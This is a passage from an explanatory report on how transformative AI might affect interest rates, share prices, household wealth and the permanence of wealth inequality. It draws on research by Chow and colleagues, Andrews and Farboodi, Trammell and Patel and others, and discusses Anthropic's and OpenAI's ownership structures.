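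Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss one case where the kind of growth matters. If AI keeps inventing desirable new products, such as treatments that slow ageing, an extra dollar could remain very valuable even to people who are already rich, so they would keep saving. The same could happen if people care only about how their consumption compares with that of others, because growth that raises everyone's consumption equally would not make anyone feel richer. In both cases the prospect of growth would not change interest rates, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

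### Why share prices can fall while dividends rise

AI affects a share in two opposite ways. Higher profits raise its future dividends, but a higher interest rate makes those dividends worth less today. If next year's dividend is D and dividends grow at the same rate g as consumption, the price is:

P = D/(r − g) = D/[ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g]

With impatience of 3 per cent, γ of 2, no extinction risk and growth of 2 per cent a year, the interest rate is 7 per cent, and a share that will pay $100 next year costs 100/0.05 = $2,000. If investors learn that growth will be 10 per cent instead, the interest rate rises to 23 per cent and the price drops to 100/0.13, or about $769. The owner has lost 62 per cent on paper, even though every dividend after the first will be larger than previously expected.

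If an owner keeps the holding and reinvests the dividends, it grows by 23 per cent a year instead of 7 per cent, and after about seven years it is worth more than it would have been without the boom. Someone who has to sell in the first few years, perhaps because they have lost their job, takes the loss and misses the recovery.

If γ is 1, the two effects cancel and the price does not change. If γ is below 1, faster growth raises share prices. Chow and colleagues express this through the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1/γ. (One sentence of their draft has the condition backwards, but the example after it is right.) Studies of the whole economy often assume an elasticity below 1, while studies of asset prices usually assume one above 1. The one mortgage study that Chow and colleagues cite gives 0.1, which would make share prices fall very sharply on news of faster growth,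 but British-style mortgage choices are too narrow a basis for settling the disagreement.

Extinction risk always lowers share prices in this formula, because it raises the interest rate without raising any dividend. Chow and colleagues also note that a government might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI, and that some AI companies might promise in advance to give away profits above a certain level. For these reasons they consider interest rates a better guide than share prices to what investors expect from AI.

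### Testing the rule on past growth

The rule is standard theory, but economists had found only weak signs of it in the data. Chow and colleagues suspected that measurement was the problem. Most bonds pay fixed amounts of money, so to calculate the real interest rate, researchers had to subtract expected inflation from the yield, and they usually estimated it from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with prices, which show the real rate directly. They also collected professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries.

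In the inflation-linked bond data, a country whose expected growth was one percentage point higher tended to have a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. When a country's expected growth changed, its real rate tended to move in the same direction, by about half as much on average. High real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

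Real rates do move with expected growth, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Ageing populations and international lending also affect rates, and Chow and colleagues had not yet finished the part of the study that would test cause and effect. No country in the data expected anything like 30 per cent growth, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. Taking half a point per point of growth as an estimate of γ also implies that share prices would rise on news of faster growth, though Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact figure.

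For extinction risk, the evidence comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but nobody has observed how an economy behaves when everyone fears dying at once.

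Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly mistaken.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Interest rates move for many reasons, so it is more direct to look at how they react to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The paper revises *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), which covered only 2023 and 2024 and also included the Chinese company DeepSeek.

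Bond yields, the yearly returns buyers earn by holding bonds until they mature, fell around model releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point. It usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model. Yields should have risen if investors had learned that faster growth or extinction was more likely.

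To check whether the falls were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes around them. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that falls as extreme as those within 15 trading days of a release would occur about 4 per cent of the time if releases had no effect. Over 30 trading days the figure was 13 per cent, which is too high to rule out chance.

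They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases followed by earlier dates and showed no clear change around the other 13. This makes coincidence less likely, since unrelated economic news would have had to line up with the changes in forecasts. Dropping any one release made little difference, but dropping certain pairs or trios removed the statistical significance.

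Taken at face value, the interest-rate rule with γ at 2 implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. The extreme outcome could be extinction or an economy so rich that money stops mattering. Bond prices cannot be used to distinguish the two, because a bond is worthless to its owner in either case. It is hard to see why signs of faster AI progress would make investors expect so much less growth, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider the model's assumptions implausible.

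Inequality is a better explanation. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who mainly hold safe bonds miss out on the gains and may lose their wages, so they save more, and interest rates fall while the economy booms. In the results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6 to over 20 per cent. In an earlier model, from Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), competition for a larger share of future wealth pushed interest rates up instead.

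Another possibility is that AI enriches people who save most of what they gain, and their savings push rates down. A third is that faster growth would make the American government more likely to repay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the cost of insuring against an American default did not change much around the releases.

Bondholders fall behind shareholders under either explanation. If the simple rule holds, a long-term bond could lose most of its value as transformative AI approaches. In Maresca's model, the bond keeps its value but earns almost nothing while shareholders grow rich.

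### AI shares as insurance

People who expect AI to take their jobs might buy AI shares as insurance, since the shares should pay most when the jobs disappear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the instructions, the preface and most of one appendix, and AI agents wrote the rest. In the preface, Chen acknowledges that the paper contains some minor mathematical errors.

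The model includes a yearly chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. When one occurs, the economy grows by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to it as before. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. Households therefore pay extra for AI shares before a singularity happens. They would rather buy the stakes of founders and early investors, or shares in companies that don't exist yet, but those are not for sale.

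| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. If the singularity has a one in five chance of killing everyone, the ratio falls to 1.7, because AI shares only work as insurance for investors who survive.

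Like other insurance, AI shares are a poor investment if the event they insure against never happens. In the model, with a 1 per cent chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares return about 6 per cent in a year without one, while other shares return nearly 10 per cent. People who most need this insurance also have the most trouble buying it. The renter depends entirely on wages but has no savings to buy shares with, while the investor holds far more AI shares than insuring a salary would require.

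The evidence for this effect is thin. Chen points out that the NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 per cent more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. Rising profits could explain much of that, and the S&P 500 contains many AI companies too. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the S&P 500 and at Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and found that both behaved much the same near model releases as near random dates. If investors were buying AI shares as insurance, one might expect news of faster progress to raise Nvidia's price.

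### What today's prices can and cannot reveal

Real interest rates have risen considerably since 2022. The American government's 10-year inflation-protected bonds yielded 1.6 per cent at the end of that year, according to Chow and colleagues. The yield had reached 2.36 per cent by 13 July 2026, compared with a long-term average of 0.99 per cent (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026), and 2.95 per cent by 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). At an auction in August, 30-year inflation-protected bonds sold at a similar yield of 2.973 per cent (Eastmoney, *美国财政部拍卖80亿美元30年期通胀保值国债（TIPS） 得标利率2.973% 投标倍数2.82*, 2026, in Chinese).

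These rates are far below the 31 per cent that the simple rule implies for 30 per cent growth, so investors as a group are evidently not confident that such growth will begin soon. Chow and colleagues calculated, half in jest, that the 1.6 per cent rate of 2022 corresponded to American growth of 2.6 per cent a year over the next decade. By the same calculation, today's rate would correspond to about 4 per cent.

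But a modest rate is compatible with a substantial chance of transformative AI. Suppose the 10-year rate would be 2 per cent without it, and that with it, growth would jump to 30 per cent after five years. If investors were certain of the jump, the 10-year rate would be about 16 per cent. If they gave it a 50 per cent chance, the rate would be under 7 per cent, and a 12 per cent chance would produce today's 2.95 per cent. The rate rises slowly with the probability because a bond's price is an average over the possible futures, and most of that average comes from the futures in which rates stay low and the bond is worth more.

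The answer depends heavily on what the rate would be without AI, which nobody can observe. Today's rate implies a 24 per cent chance of the jump if the rate without AI would be 1 per cent, and no chance if it would be 2.95 per cent. Government borrowing and central-bank policy also affect real rates, and Lange reports that consumer prices rose 4.1 per cent in the year to October 2026, so the increase in rates since 2022 may have little to do with AI. If Maresca's model is right, low rates would not be evidence against transformative AI.

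AI share prices are even harder to interpret. Chen describes the S&P 500's price-to-dividend ratio as historically high, and Anthropic listed at well over a trillion dollars. Such prices show that investors expect very large profits, but not whether those profits would come from an ordinary successful industry or from replacing nearly all human work. Some of the price may also be a premium for insurance or the result of overoptimism.

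### What the three households' assets would be worth

The share-price example can be extended to the three households as an illustration. Growth jumps from 2 to 10 per cent, and shares immediately lose 62 per cent, then return 23 per cent a year with dividends reinvested. The price of ordinary houses halves. The homeowner starts with a $400,000 house and a $100,000 mortgage, and the figures ignore mortgage repayments.

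| Value after ten years | Controlled AI, wide ownership | Concentrated control | Gradual loss of control | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | No assets | No assets | No assets | No assets |
| Homeowner | About $710,000 | The same, if the controlling group allows it | The same in dollars, but a much smaller share of the total | Whatever the AI systems allow |
| Investor | From $610 million to $3 billion or more | The same, if the controlling group allows it | The same in dollars, but a much smaller share of the total | Whatever the AI systems allow |

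Under controlled AI with wide ownership, the homeowner's $200,000 index fund first falls to about $77,000 and then grows to about $610,000. Without the boom it would have reached about $390,000. The house loses half its value but the mortgage does not shrink, so the home equity falls by two thirds, to $100,000. If the mortgage has a fixed rate, the family keeps its low rate while new borrowers pay far more.

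The investor's $200 million outside private AI companies would grow to about $610 million if it matched the index fund. The return on the $800 million in private AI companies could be almost anything. If it also matched the index fund, the investor would have about $3 billion, or 4,300 times as much as the homeowner, compared with 2,000 times today. The ratio would roughly double only because the investor doesn't have a large share of the fortune in an ordinary house. If every private company failed, the investor would have 860 times as much as the homeowner. If companies holding nine tenths of the private money failed, the remaining tenth would have to grow about thirtyfold in ten years for the private holdings as a whole to match the index fund.

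The renter has only future wages. If the salary fell to $21,000, as in the earlier simulation, thirty years of it would have a present value of about $91,000 at an interest rate of 23 per cent, compared with $920,000 today. Some of that fall comes from the higher interest rate, which does not hurt a person who spends each year's pay as it arrives, but the renter would still lose nearly two thirds of the salary.

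Under concentrated control, the owners also risk having their assets seized. If the group in charge had a 5 per cent chance each year of seizing the homeowner's fund, the chance of it doing so within ten years would be 40 per cent. The investor's shares in AI companies may be in more danger than the homeowner's house, because they are worth more to the group.

If people lose control gradually, their holdings shrink as a share of total wealth. If total wealth grew by 40 per cent a year, it would multiply by 29 in ten years, while the index fund would only triple. The homeowner might gain in one way, because AI systems bidding for land would raise the price of the plot under the house, but the same bidding would raise the renter's rent.

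If people saw a sudden takeover coming, they would try to spend their money while they could. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* predicts that productive assets would then have low prices and things people can enjoy at once would have high ones. The homeowner's house would probably keep its value best, since the family could live in it in the meantime. The investor's private shares would probably lose the most value, because most of their expected profits are many years away.

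## Whether the ranking of fortunes becomes permanent

Knowing who was rich a thousand years ago is little help in predicting who is rich today. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, suggests that AI could change this, so that the division of resources soon after machines match people would last for a very long time. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, restates a later version of the argument, which rests on three premises:

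- Machines do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody can earn a fortune by working.
- Everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so every fortune earns the same return.
- Governments neither seize fortunes nor tax them heavily.

If all three hold, every fortune grows at the same rate and the ranking stays the same. The argument also requires that all owners reinvest the same fraction of their income and that each fortune stays undivided when its owner dies.

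The lasting ranking would be the one at the end of the transition, which may differ greatly from today's. Alexander points out that shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude just before full automation and create a new class of billionaires. In the ten-year illustration above, the investor ended up between 860 and 4,300 times as rich as the homeowner. Under this argument, the ratio between their fortunes would stay at whatever it was when machines took over the last of the work.

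### Christiano's argument

Christiano starts from a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls this year's resources also controls the resources they produce next year. If everyone reinvested everything, total resources would grow but each person's share would never change. If some people spend part of their income, their share shrinks until very patient owners hold almost everything, and then shares stop changing.

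The model plainly does not describe the present. Christiano gives four reasons and argues that machine intelligence could reverse each of them:

| Why shares drift today | What machine intelligence could change |
|---|---|
| Parents have little control over what the next generation values | Owners could choose the aims of new machines |
| Someone with 1% of capital receives only about 0.3% of world income, because most income is wages | The same owner would have about 1% of the machine workers too, and so about 1% of all income |
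| Governments tax large holdings and redistribute the money | Machines might gain political representation and defend the aims they share with their owners |
| Owners die, and their successors manage the money differently | A machine manager could share its owner's aims exactly and last indefinitely |

The change in income follows from full automation, as long as people own the machines. The changes involving aims and managers also require owners to be able to control their machines' goals. The political change is the least convincing because machines would have to gain a say in government and use it on their owners' behalf. If only people vote, a majority with little capital can still tax the minority with a lot.

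Chance events regularly move wealth from one owner to another, but Christiano argues that they would do less to change the order of fortunes if machines were the ones finding windfalls. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's resources would own about 1 per cent of those machines and could expect about 1 per cent of the windfalls. Christiano considers the whole argument plausible but far from certain, and warns that the same transition might shift influence to machines with alien values.

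### Laine's essay and its later correction

Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), explains in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* why newcomers might no longer be able to overtake the rich. The comparison with Norway came from his blog, No Set Gauge.

Rich people have trouble hiring outstanding talent because they often can't recognise it, few outstanding people exist, and many of those care more about their own projects than about pay. The Wright brothers, with only the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. By contrast, an AI that is an outstanding researcher can be copied for anyone who can pay for the chips. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI without looking for human founders. Laine concludes that people who have significant capital when AI replaces labour will have "a permanent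 advantage".

Laine also doubts that politics will make fortunes more equal. The essay draws on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes large past reductions to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. But Laine allows that a new political movement might grow quickly once people have no jobs to fill their time. Laine expects AI to affect politics less than any other career, since voters probably want human politicians and politicians write the rules. A person without capital could therefore still rise through politics, which is an exception to the premise that people can no longer advance through work.

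Laine later added a note saying that many readers had misunderstood the essay. Laine meant "capital" to include factories and data centres as well as money. The main concern was that society would have less reason to care about humans in general, while existing powers became more effective and harder to remove. Inequality between people was a lesser concern. The essay is therefore weaker support for a forecast about private fortunes than its title suggests, although it still contains the sentence about a permanent advantage.

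### When inequality would settle

Trammell and Patel state the conditions for permanence more precisely. They argue that after full automation, income inequality would stop rising if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. It would settle at a very high level, and they suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an example.

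If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mixture of assets, the American coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the coefficient for wealth, because each person's income would be proportional to their wealth. But poorer owners hold much of their wealth in houses, which may do badly, while richer owners hold shares:

| American households, by wealth | Portion of publicly traded shares they owned in 2023 |
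|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, these figures would give a Gini coefficient of 0.90. The true coefficient is probably higher, since ownership within the richest 1 per cent is very unequal. At 0.95, the average gap between two people's incomes would be 1.9 times the average income. The highest Gini coefficient on record for income within a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

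Inequality could stabilize at 0.95 only if all four conditions held. Trammell and Patel expect differences in saving and returns to push inequality higher.

### What happens when people save differently

Suppose two people each have $1 million and earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests 90 per cent of this income, so the fortune grows by 18 per cent a year. The other reinvests 60 per cent, so that fortune grows by 12 per cent. After 50 years the first person has about $3.9 billion, roughly 14 times the second person's $290 million. The first person spends $20,000 in the first year while the second spends $80,000, but after about 27 years the first is spending more.

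Differences in saving matter much more when returns are high. If both people earned 5 per cent, the saver would be only about twice as rich after 50 years. In today's economy, heavy saving by the rich also tends to lower the return on capital and raise wages. Full automation would prevent both effects.

Trammell and Patel argue that if nearly all income comes from investments, anyone who persistently saves more than others eventually ends up near the top. They do not assume that the rich will go on saving more than the poor. They therefore predict growing inequality but not a fixed ranking, since a patient family can overtake a richer, less patient one.

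Suppose the homeowner's whole $500,000 and the investor's $1 billion both earn 20 per cent a year, and the homeowner reinvests 90 per cent of the returns while the investor reinvests 60 per cent. The homeowner's family would catch up after about 146 years. In the first year, however, the family has to live on $10,000, while the investor spends $80 million. A family with a small fortune cannot sustain the saving rate needed to overtake a large one unless it has another income.

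For now, wages provide that other income, and workers can use them to buy shares. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of physical capital and AI can pay for further automation without workers' savings. Breakaway can happen even if the latest step in automation reduces total output, provided it shifts enough income to the owners of AI. It need not make workers poor, since wages can keep rising if AI is a poor enough substitute for people. The renter could still buy shares until wages fell too low to save from, which could be much later.

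### Why returns may differ

Differences in budget weaken the premise that everyone will get equally good investment advice. Trammell and Patel expect equally good advice for people with the same budget for it, but expensive research is worthwhile only for someone with a lot to invest. Piketty's evidence that large fortunes earn higher returns includes American university endowments. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, partly because they had a wider choice of investments.

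In the two-saver example, a higher return can make up for lower saving. If the investor earned 30 per cent and the homeowner 20 per cent, both fortunes would grow by 18 per cent a year and the homeowner would never catch up.

New companies currently help keep the ranking of fortunes from becoming permanent. Much economic growth comes from small firms that expand quickly by taking customers from older ones. The founders and early employees of these small firms receive part of the gain, and many were not rich before. New companies therefore increase inequality within a generation but stop old fortunes from taking all the gains. If machines started the companies, the founders' share would go to the machines' owners. Outside investors would still receive their share, but large private investors have better access to young companies than the public does.

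The ranking of countries might also become permanent. Poor countries have caught up mainly by importing equipment that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that once workers are unnecessary, national incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital per person that each country started with. Countries with valuable natural resources are an exception, but it may be a small one, since such resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

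### Inheritance and trusts

Most people who save today do so from their wages when they are young, then spend the savings in retirement. Their savings also help pay for the equipment that raises the next generation's wages. If wages no longer mattered, young people would depend on what their parents give them. Talent and education would then make little difference to a child's eventual wealth, which would depend on how much wealth the parents have per child and what fraction of it they pass on.

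Trammell and Patel think full automation would make one generation's overspending almost impossible to undo. Today, the children of an heir who squanders a fortune can still earn a living and perhaps start a company. After full automation, an heir who spent half the family's capital would halve the family's share of the world's wealth, and the family could regain its place only by saving more, earning more or taking more risk than others.

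Families who foresee this have a strong reason to restrict what their heirs can do with the wealth. A trust can hold wealth for descendants without letting them spend it quickly. In earlier centuries, families could use a legal device called a fee tail to keep land from being sold or divided, but most Western countries have abolished it. AI managers might be better than human trustees at keeping to a fixed policy, which would remove one of the main reasons that large fortunes have not lasted.

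Charitable foundations could also outgrow most families. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. At a return of 20 per cent, a foundation that spent the minimum would grow by about 15 per cent a year, faster than the fortune of the person in the earlier example who reinvests 60 per cent.

If people lived much longer, the same forces would create a wealth gap between parents and their children. Parents who kept their capital until death would see it compound for decades while their adult children had almost nothing. Trammell and Patel think parents would probably respond by passing on their wealth much earlier.

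### Risk and the Kelly rule

People who save equally and have the same opportunities can still end up with very different fortunes because they take different risks. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to risk. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes a fortune grow as fast as possible over a long series of gambles.

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and each win pays as much as the stake. The Kelly rule is to stake 20 per cent of current wealth each time:

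| Portion of wealth staked each time | Growth per bet, averaged over all gamblers | Growth per bet for a typical gambler |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

Gamblers who stake half their wealth have high average wealth because a few become enormously rich, but most end up with almost nothing. Those who stake 5 per cent are safe but fall behind. Trammell and Patel cite a result that if everyone saves equally and has the same choice of investments, then under some technical conditions people who follow something close to the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. They add that the rule isn't best in any other sense. Someone who would hate to lose a fifth of their wealth on one bet has good reason to stake less.

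Trammell and Patel therefore expect most wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way. They advise anyone lower in the ranking who wants a noticeable share of the world's wealth to take unusually large risks, knowing that doing so will probably bankrupt them.

Some families could still move up the ranking by gambling. At fair odds, a family with $500,000 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of turning it into $1 billion through a quick series of bets. If ten million such families tried, about 5,000 would become billionaires and enter the top of the ranking, and the rest would lose everything.

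### Models in which fortunes can vanish

The condition that nobody suffers a shock to their wealth is the hardest to believe. In some economists' models, fortunes regularly disappear, so inequality can be high without anyone's place in the ranking being permanent.

In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) assume that each household has a yearly chance p of losing all its assets and keeping only its wages. The loss could represent a death without heirs, a failed business or a generation that overspends. In the simplest version, every household earns the same return. Between losses, a household's total wealth, including the value of its future wages, grows at a yearly rate of p × α, where α is capital's share of income after depreciation.

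A household that avoids ruin for t years multiplies its wealth by e^(pαt), and a fraction e^(−pt) of households are that lucky. Together these give the fraction of households, among those with the same wages, whose wealth exceeds x times its starting level:

fraction above x = x^(−1/α)

If α is 0.2, about 1 household in 100,000 has more than ten times its starting wealth, compared with about 1 in 100 if α is 0.5. Automation raises α, so it makes very large fortunes more common. As α approaches 1, a tiny minority comes to hold nearly all the wealth.

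The formula does not include the chance of ruin. If households lose their fortunes twice as often, the survivors' wealth grows twice as fast, because capital is scarcer and earns more. So as long as α stays the same, the risk of ruin affects how quickly households change rank but not how unequal their wealth is. If trusts and a more stable world made ruin very rare, wealth could be just as unequal, but households would change rank far less often. With no risk of ruin, any starting distribution would persist, as in the permanence argument.

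The simplest version produces much less inequality at the top than the United States has, so Moll and colleagues add risky investments and then calculate the effect of automating routine jobs since 1980. Their measure of inequality among top incomes, which corresponds to α in the formula above, rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75 per cent of the increase that other economists have estimated from American data. At 0.54, about 1 in 70 people with high incomes has at least ten times the lowest income in that group, and at 0.65 about 1 in 35 does. The calculation supports the link between automation and concentrated wealth, but it covers a period when people still did most of the work.

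Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, follows 2,000 simulated households for 600 periods while machines go from doing half of all tasks to about 95 per cent. Some households earn persistently higher returns than others. The standard deviation of returns is 5 percentage points, as in studies of real households, and an advantage shrinks by 8 per cent each period. A household that starts out earning 5 points more than average can expect to earn only about 2 points more after ten periods. With no taxes, the results depend heavily on how much returns differ:

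| Standard deviation of returns | Gini coefficient for wealth | Wealth held by the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 24% |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 39% |

In the middle case, the coefficient starts at about 0.6, so almost complete automation barely changes inequality. The result is far from Trammell and Patel's 0.95, but two of Wossnig's assumptions make such an extreme result unlikely. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.6, so more capital does not crowd out labour's income as Trammell and Patel expect it to after full automation. And in each period, households with little wealth replace 2 per cent of the existing ones. Only about 13 per cent of the original households are left after 100 periods, so no family could keep its place for long, whatever happened to returns.

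The simulation is good evidence that small, lasting differences in returns can produce most of the wealth inequality seen in rich countries. It cannot show whether the ranking becomes permanent, because it assumes that households are replaced, which prevents a permanent ranking. Whether real families would face anything like a 2 per cent turnover depends on how well trusts work and how long people live.

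### Heirs, space and later generations

A popular version of the argument in Silicon Valley is that people have only a few years left to escape a "permanent underclass". Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* replies that a permanent oligarchy is only a narrow possibility between human extinction and plenty for everyone. This is a judgement about probabilities, but the post gives no figures. The earlier essay is more useful here because it describes specific ways the ranking of fortunes could change even if people survive and keep private property.

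One objection to a permanent ranking is that rich people may have many heirs, whereas the prediction rests on an unstated assumption that a fortune stays in one piece. If a tycoon and each descendant have four children, each great-grandchild inherits one sixty-fourth of the fortune. Astral Codex Ten says artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands of children, but doubts that this would matter much, because other rich people would keep their fortunes whole.

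Alexander also thinks that very high returns would make the division of estates less important. That is true when comparing heirs with people who live on a fixed income, but not with other investors, because equal returns raise every fortune in proportion. If the investor's descendants had four children each and the homeowner's had one, the investor's heirs would lose their 2,000-fold lead in about six generations at any rate of return. Family size could therefore change the ranking substantially, though the families at the very top would probably be those that had few children or left everything to one child.

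The settlement of space might also change who owns what. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars, compared with about 3,000 billionaires on Earth today, and somebody would have to decide who owned the new land. The premise that existing property will be respected doesn't settle how to divide things that nobody owns yet. A government could give every settler an equal plot, but if the people who pay for the settlers' ships claim the land, the new property will follow the old distribution.

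Alexander also suggests that settlement could make inequality less visible. Rich people might live on worlds of their own, or compete for residents by offering good conditions. If they filled the galaxy with their own descendants and treated them equally, the descendants would eventually outnumber everyone else and measured inequality would be low. None of this would help people left on Earth catch up. It is a reason to doubt that a permanent ranking means most people live among others who are much richer, but it doesn't count against any of the three premises.

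Early savers could also end up richer than everyone born later. Suppose that medicine conquers ageing, and that after a thousand years 8 billion people from the start are still alive, along with 92 billion born since. The older group has had centuries to invest, including any universal basic income it received, while a newborn has only just begun. At 18 per cent growth a year, even a 30-year head start makes a fortune about 140 times as large. So even if work builds no fortunes, returns are equal and property is safe, the main division may not be between today's rich and today's poor, since both could be far richer than anyone born later.

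But today's rich would still be far ahead of today's poor. Suppose the renter receives a basic income and invests $25,000 of it at the end of each year, earning 20 per cent, and the investor reinvests everything. The renter's payments are worth as much as a single gift of $125,000 at the start, because that sum would earn $25,000 a year. However long both live, the investor stays at least 8,000 times as rich as the renter. The renter would keep catching up only if the payments grew about as fast as the fortunes.

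## Whether property is safe when a few people control AI

The argument that the ranking of fortunes will become permanent assumes that nobody seizes them. That assumption is least safe when a small group controls AI, because the same group may decide which property claims to honour. Expropriation by such a group is a different danger from a democratic tax on the rich, which owners can foresee and vote on.

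The group might be the leaders of an AI company, a government, or a faction that seizes power. Each would have its own reasons to respect the property of wealthy outsiders:

| Group in control | Why it might honour outsiders' claims | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | They need investors' money, and the law that protects outside shareholders also protects their own shares | The company can pay for its own growth, or becomes stronger than the state |
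| Government | Courts and voters restrain it, and it wants investment | A war begins, or officials can safely ignore the courts |
| Faction | It may need supporters at home and suppliers abroad | AI can do the work of both |

### What company leaders owe outside shareholders

A company's leaders rarely need to confiscate shares to leave outside shareholders with very little, because they decide how the company spends its money and whether it pays dividends. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will pay no dividends. For now, then, its shareholders can profit only by selling their shares.

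Public shareholders also have little chance of changing the policy, because the founders' single Class F share outvotes all the public's shares combined. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent and keep their say over the controlling vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use that vote, it is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The controlling vote lapses if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

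The trust that elects most of the board is a check on the founders, but the public does not choose the trustees. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, is one of the four current trustees, and a fifth seat is vacant. Employees other than the founders hold another class of stock that carries votes on a few matters and no right to profits. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

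The directors also don't have to put shareholders first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors strike this balance only if they hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The investor could meet that test, but the homeowner could not meet it alone.

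Directors can use this freedom to give away part of the company. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the total, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price they were worth about $70 billion. People who bought shares in November could read about the fund beforehand, so nobody took anything from them, but later directors might give away more than shareholders would like.

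Some shareholders have a stronger position because the company needs something else from them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance its purchases, also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. If Anthropic treated Broadcom badly as a shareholder, it would risk trouble with a supplier, whereas an index fund that was treated badly could only sell its shares. Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. A company that expects to raise money on that scale again has a good reason to treat existing investors well, but that reason would disappear if AI became profitable enough to pay for all further expansion.

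### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI once limited what its owners could gain. Under the structure it adopted in 2019, the first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and any further profit belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. An investor who put in $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. At 23 per cent a year, the return on shares in the earlier illustration, the investment would take about 22 years to reach the cap. If AI multiplied the investment's value by a thousand in a year, the nonprofit would get nine tenths of the total.

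OpenAI also warned investors that it might be hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence, and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Even the maximum return under the cap, 100 times the original stake, would be worth little if money no longer bought anything important.

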